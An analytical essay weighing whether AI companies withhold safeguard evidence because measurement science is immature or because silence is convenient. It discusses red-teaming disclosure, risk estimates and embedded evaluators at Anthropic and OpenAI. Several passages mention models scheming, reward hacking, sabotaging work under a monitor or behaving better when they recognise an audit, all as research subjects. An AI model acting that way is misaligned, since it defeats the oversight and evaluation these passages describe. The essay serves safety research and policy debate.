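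Some of the companies' harshest critics agree with them about this gap. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they write that researchers lack even a theoretical approach to measuring what a model would tend to do in new situations. Even a test that gives a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved can't rule out misalignment, though it can reveal it. Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about misuse, which testers could assess in principle if those testers were better than attackers at finding ways to exploit a model.

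*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts unsolved problems by cause. A problem may persist because scientists disagree, because AI doesn't fit established risk management, or because companies poorly implement what everyone already accepts. The chapter on mitigation lists nine problems. Seven concern technical safeguards, such as whether training a model to forget dangerous knowledge has a lasting effect, and the paper attributes none of these to bad implementation. It does attribute the other two, which concern documentation and incident reporting, to bad implementation. On this classification, missing science can explain why developers can't prove that their safeguards work, but not why they document them poorly.

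### The case that silence is convenient

Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a MIRI series that presents its authors' own views. None of the frameworks included a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe before and after safeguards. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding of the risks does not excuse this omission, since a good assessment would report high uncertainty. They consider even a guess better than no number because others can criticise it. They point out that NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt.

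Collman and colleagues attribute the omission to incentives. They expect that an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether AI companies should exist. Companies are therefore under pressure to avoid making such an estimate, in ways they can plausibly deny. Collman and colleagues acknowledge that they can only guess how much of the problem is honest error, habit, motivated reasoning or cynicism.

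Collman and colleagues show that companies benefit from silence, but companies would benefit from it just as much if the methods really were missing. They also assume that an honest estimate would be alarming, because they think AI research is very likely to cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. A company that sincerely thought its risks were small would have less reason to hide them. Some of their evidence is also out of date, since they reviewed OpenAI's framework from December 2023. The 2025 version requires a measure of efficacy and a threshold for every safeguard, at least internally.

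Their demand for numbers doesn't depend on any of this, since it would be reasonable even if every company were sincere.

### Attackers, competitors, costs and courts

Companies also have more specific reasons to withhold evidence. Each reason covers some kinds of information much better than others.

| Reason | What it could explain | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of helping attackers | Withholding working jailbreaks and known blind spots | Withholding the number of testers or the judge's error rate |
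| Competition | Withholding details of training and computing power | Withholding which version of a model the testers attacked |
| Cost | Not running large uplift trials | Withholding facts already in the company's records |
| Legal liability | Avoiding specific claims that might prove false | Withholding results with their limits clearly stated |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the first two reasons, that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. On cost, Ziosi and colleagues note that some assessments need many qualified participants or a lot of computing power.

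Competitive concerns can keep a great deal of evidence from readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, not whether safeguards work. Anthropic cooperated with the report but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Anthropic may well have been right about what rivals could learn.

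It is harder to judge how much liability matters. The Forum mentions legal considerations only in passing. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk may make companies wary of giving precise figures, but its good-faith exception should protect companies that report test results honestly.

### What rivals published with the same tools

Missing methods don't fully explain the missing arguments, because companies with similar resources publish different amounts. Anthropic published red-team hours, an uplift trial and a forecast about jailbreaks, then reported how the forecast had turned out, while xAI withdrew its two numerical criteria. The companies that publish less could evidently have done much of what they leave out, because a competitor had already done it.

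Even the best published work stops before the last step, which is to estimate real risk from test results. Anthropic set no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, and Clymer and colleagues completed their calculation only for a hypothetical company, with expert guesses as inputs. We would expect this if no one is able to take that last step.

Rivals may also choose different tests for honest reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models and published the results. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that designing such tests involves so many choices that no single team could explore them all. Some of the published findings were unflattering to Anthropic, rating OpenAI's o3 as better aligned than Claude.

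Companies that publish very different amounts can also be similarly willing to share evidence privately. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. The companies seem to mind scrutiny less than losing control over what the public sees.

### Facts that cost little to report

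Missing methods can't explain why a developer leaves out how long people tested a safeguard, which version they attacked or how often the judge was wrong. FAR.AI published its own judge's miss rate, even though it was embarrassingly high. But Anthropic disclosed in Claude Fable 5's system card, and not in its launch post, that most of the bounty testing had targeted a different model. It also left out the number of tasks in its automated red-teaming comparison. These omissions are the clearest evidence that immature science doesn't fully explain the missing arguments.

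These omissions are weaker evidence of deliberate concealment. A company trying to mislead people would mainly omit damaging figures, but some of the missing numbers might have strengthened Anthropic's case. For example, if testers had spent 500 hours on the private bounty for Fable 5, publishing that figure would have made the failure of their 2,000 submissions stronger evidence for the safeguards. Anthropic also included the caveat in its system card when it could have left it out.

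Habit is probably a large part of why the arguments are missing. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on model documentation which found that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. That research covers AI developers in general, so it is weak evidence about any one large company. But habit excuses a company less with each release, especially if its own researchers know why these numbers matter.

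### Confidence and professed ignorance

A developer that believes nobody can measure whether its safeguards work should be unsure whether they do. OpenAI nevertheless declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as very low. Both companies helped found the Forum, which had said about a year earlier that reliable methods for assessing alignment didn't exist. Methods have improved since then, but not enough for Apollo to learn much from Astra's good behaviour.

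Collman and colleagues found a clear contradiction in Anthropic's March 2025 framework. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it thought the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Yet the framework also promised a compelling case that the threats Anthropic wasn't evaluating posed no substantial risk. If Anthropic didn't understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it, it could hardly show that the risk was insubstantial.

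In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and agreed with the rating, but only because of evidence outside the report. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic may simply have argued its case badly. Missing methods and an unwelcome conclusion are both weak explanations here, because better evidence existed and supported the company.

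Companies can also reply that people often make sound judgements without validated measurements, and that companies do state their doubts. OpenAI's system card for Astra warns that seeing no failures in a test doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere. This is a fair defence of expressing a judgement, but it would be more convincing if developers also explained how much their doubts had lowered their confidence.

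### Equally immature capability tests

Immature methods don't always stop a company from seeking and reporting results. Developers routinely publish capability scores, and OpenAI arranged for outsiders to test GPT-5's abilities in hacking, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks. Yet capability tests have serious flaws too, and their scores can change greatly without any change to the model. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

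Immature methods are, however, a bigger problem for arguments about safeguards than for capability tests. Even a crude test can show that a model is able to do something, but a claim that a safeguard works has to put a limit on what attackers can achieve.

But developers also use capability tests to argue that a model can't do something and so needs lighter safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart describe this inference as a common premise of safety cases. It is just as weak as inferring from a failed red-team exercise that no jailbreak exists. High capability scores also help sell a product, unlike high attack success rates. The difference in treatment suggests that commercial value affects which immature measurements developers publish. It can't be the only influence, because OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 also covered scheming and deception, and its study with Apollo reported serious failures that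 remained after training.

### Spending on better measurement

The companies' research budgets are some of the best evidence that they are sincere, since they would be unlikely to spend this much just to maintain an excuse. OpenAI built a method for forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations and published forecasts that had been badly wrong. Anthropic paid people to break its classifiers, ran uplift trials and had AI agents look for better alignment training.

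Funding for independent measurement is also growing. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for work that includes risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and incident investigations. A lack of money is therefore a less plausible reason for poor measurement, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator.

Developers don't always apply their own methods to their newest products. OpenAI tested o3 with and without anti-scheming training in 2025, but a year later it mainly compared Astra with its predecessor. The method already existed, but a controlled comparison takes extra work for every model, which may explain the change. Outsiders can't tell whether the effort is proportionate to the risk without knowing what developers spend on measuring safeguards compared with improving capabilities.

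### Doubtful metrics in computer security

Computer security has long had a similar problem. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed attempts from 1981 to 2008 to quantify security and found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) counts 90 models and metrics in that survey. Their creators often had not compared them with real data, and many of the assumptions behind them had little support in practice.

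*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) still called security metrics one of the most important open problems in security research. Practitioners kept developing them anyway. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed separate metrics for whether an organisation had put protections in place, how effective they were and what impact they had. The Center for Internet Security defined 28 metrics of its own. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) accepts the criticism about validity but argues that people still need acceptable, if imperfect, metrics to make decisions. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, had made a similar point in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a reply to Verendel on the blog Shostack + Friends. He argued that no set of numbers correctly represents a person's health, but many aspects of health are still worth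 measuring.

Buyers of security products can also demand a reasoned argument without a risk estimate. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer products, a vendor sets out the threats its product should resist and the protections it uses. An independent laboratory then checks those claims to a stated depth, and the resulting certificate doesn't include a probability of a break-in. An AI developer could do much the same for a misuse safeguard, so doubts about metrics, though a good reason to leave out a number, don't justify leaving out the argument.

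The comparison works less well for alignment. Engineers can usually specify what a security feature should do, but nobody can list everything a well-aligned model should do. Language models may also behave better because they recognise an audit, which ordinary software seldom does.

*Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* proposes a systematic way to build metrics from security standards, but validating numerical models of security is outside its scope. Compliance checks are useful, but if AI regulators relied on them alone, they would have better-organised lists of the safeguards companies had installed without knowing whether those safeguards worked.

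### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Because Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the evaluators publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require some redactions.

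METR's November assessment of research speed shows what such evaluators can reveal even after heavy redaction. METR published its main conclusions, disclosed that Anthropic had removed evidence, and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR also assessed whether it agreed with the stated reasons for the redactions. The right to do this bears on the question of motive, because readers who can't see the evidence can learn whether an outsider who has seen it thinks the secrecy is justified.

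The November assessment also supports the companies' claim that measurement is hard. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it. METR had seen the evidence, so secrecy can't explain its uncertainty.

A month after Anthropic, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. They will look at training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late to catch some of the most serious problems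 and can't show whether a company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency".

Transluce's pilot comes closest to testing whether methods are missing. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). If Transluce finds well-validated tests whose results OpenAI hasn't shared, missing methods can't explain the missing arguments. If the tests are poor but Transluce can readily improve them, OpenAI has probably put too little effort into them. If Transluce can't suggest anything better either, OpenAI's claim that the science is immature becomes much more credible.

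Much depends on how freely the evaluators can work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mowshowitz (the blogger called thezvi in earlier sections) makes the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Altman made his promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic. Acting only after a rival has acted fits the convenience explanation, although good practices often spread this way too.

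*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) goes further and argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These are serious objections to relying on METR to stop a dangerous release. They matter less if its job is to find out whether Anthropic has a finished argument for a safeguard, since METR needs no special authority to report that it hasn't. But METR's staff may hesitate to write that about their friends' work, so it would help if evaluators with fewer ties also looked.

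### Honest reasons that don't excuse silence

A company's reason for withholding an argument doesn't settle whether it should withhold it. Suppose a developer sincerely believes that nobody can measure how often its monitor would catch a model sabotaging its work. That explains why it publishes no real-world detection rate, but it doesn't entitle the developer to claim that the monitor makes the model safe to release. The developer could still give readers useful evidence by reporting that the monitor caught 150 of the 200 acts of sabotage its testers planted, and admitting that it doesn't know how well this result carries over to real sabotage.

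A developer can publish a wide range for a risk, or no number at all, if it is concerned about the usual objection that numbers from immature methods mislead people. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and they give a similar warning about safety cases, which can't rule out unknown risks. The EU's code of practice accepts qualitative estimates of risk, which a developer can write with the knowledge it already has.

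A company might be glad of any reason to hide a weak safeguard and still be right not to publish a working jailbreak. In such cases, Collman and colleagues would accept closed sessions if the auditors and regulators had the skill to recognise inadequate arguments and the power to halt dangerous research. METR has much of that skill but, as Gyges points out, it has no power to halt research.

Not knowing whether a safeguard works should affect what a developer does as well as what it publishes. The developer can release the model to fewer people, leave a wider safety margin or wait. If it goes ahead with a full release, it has judged the risk acceptable, and it can explain that judgement even if it can't reliably quantify the risk.
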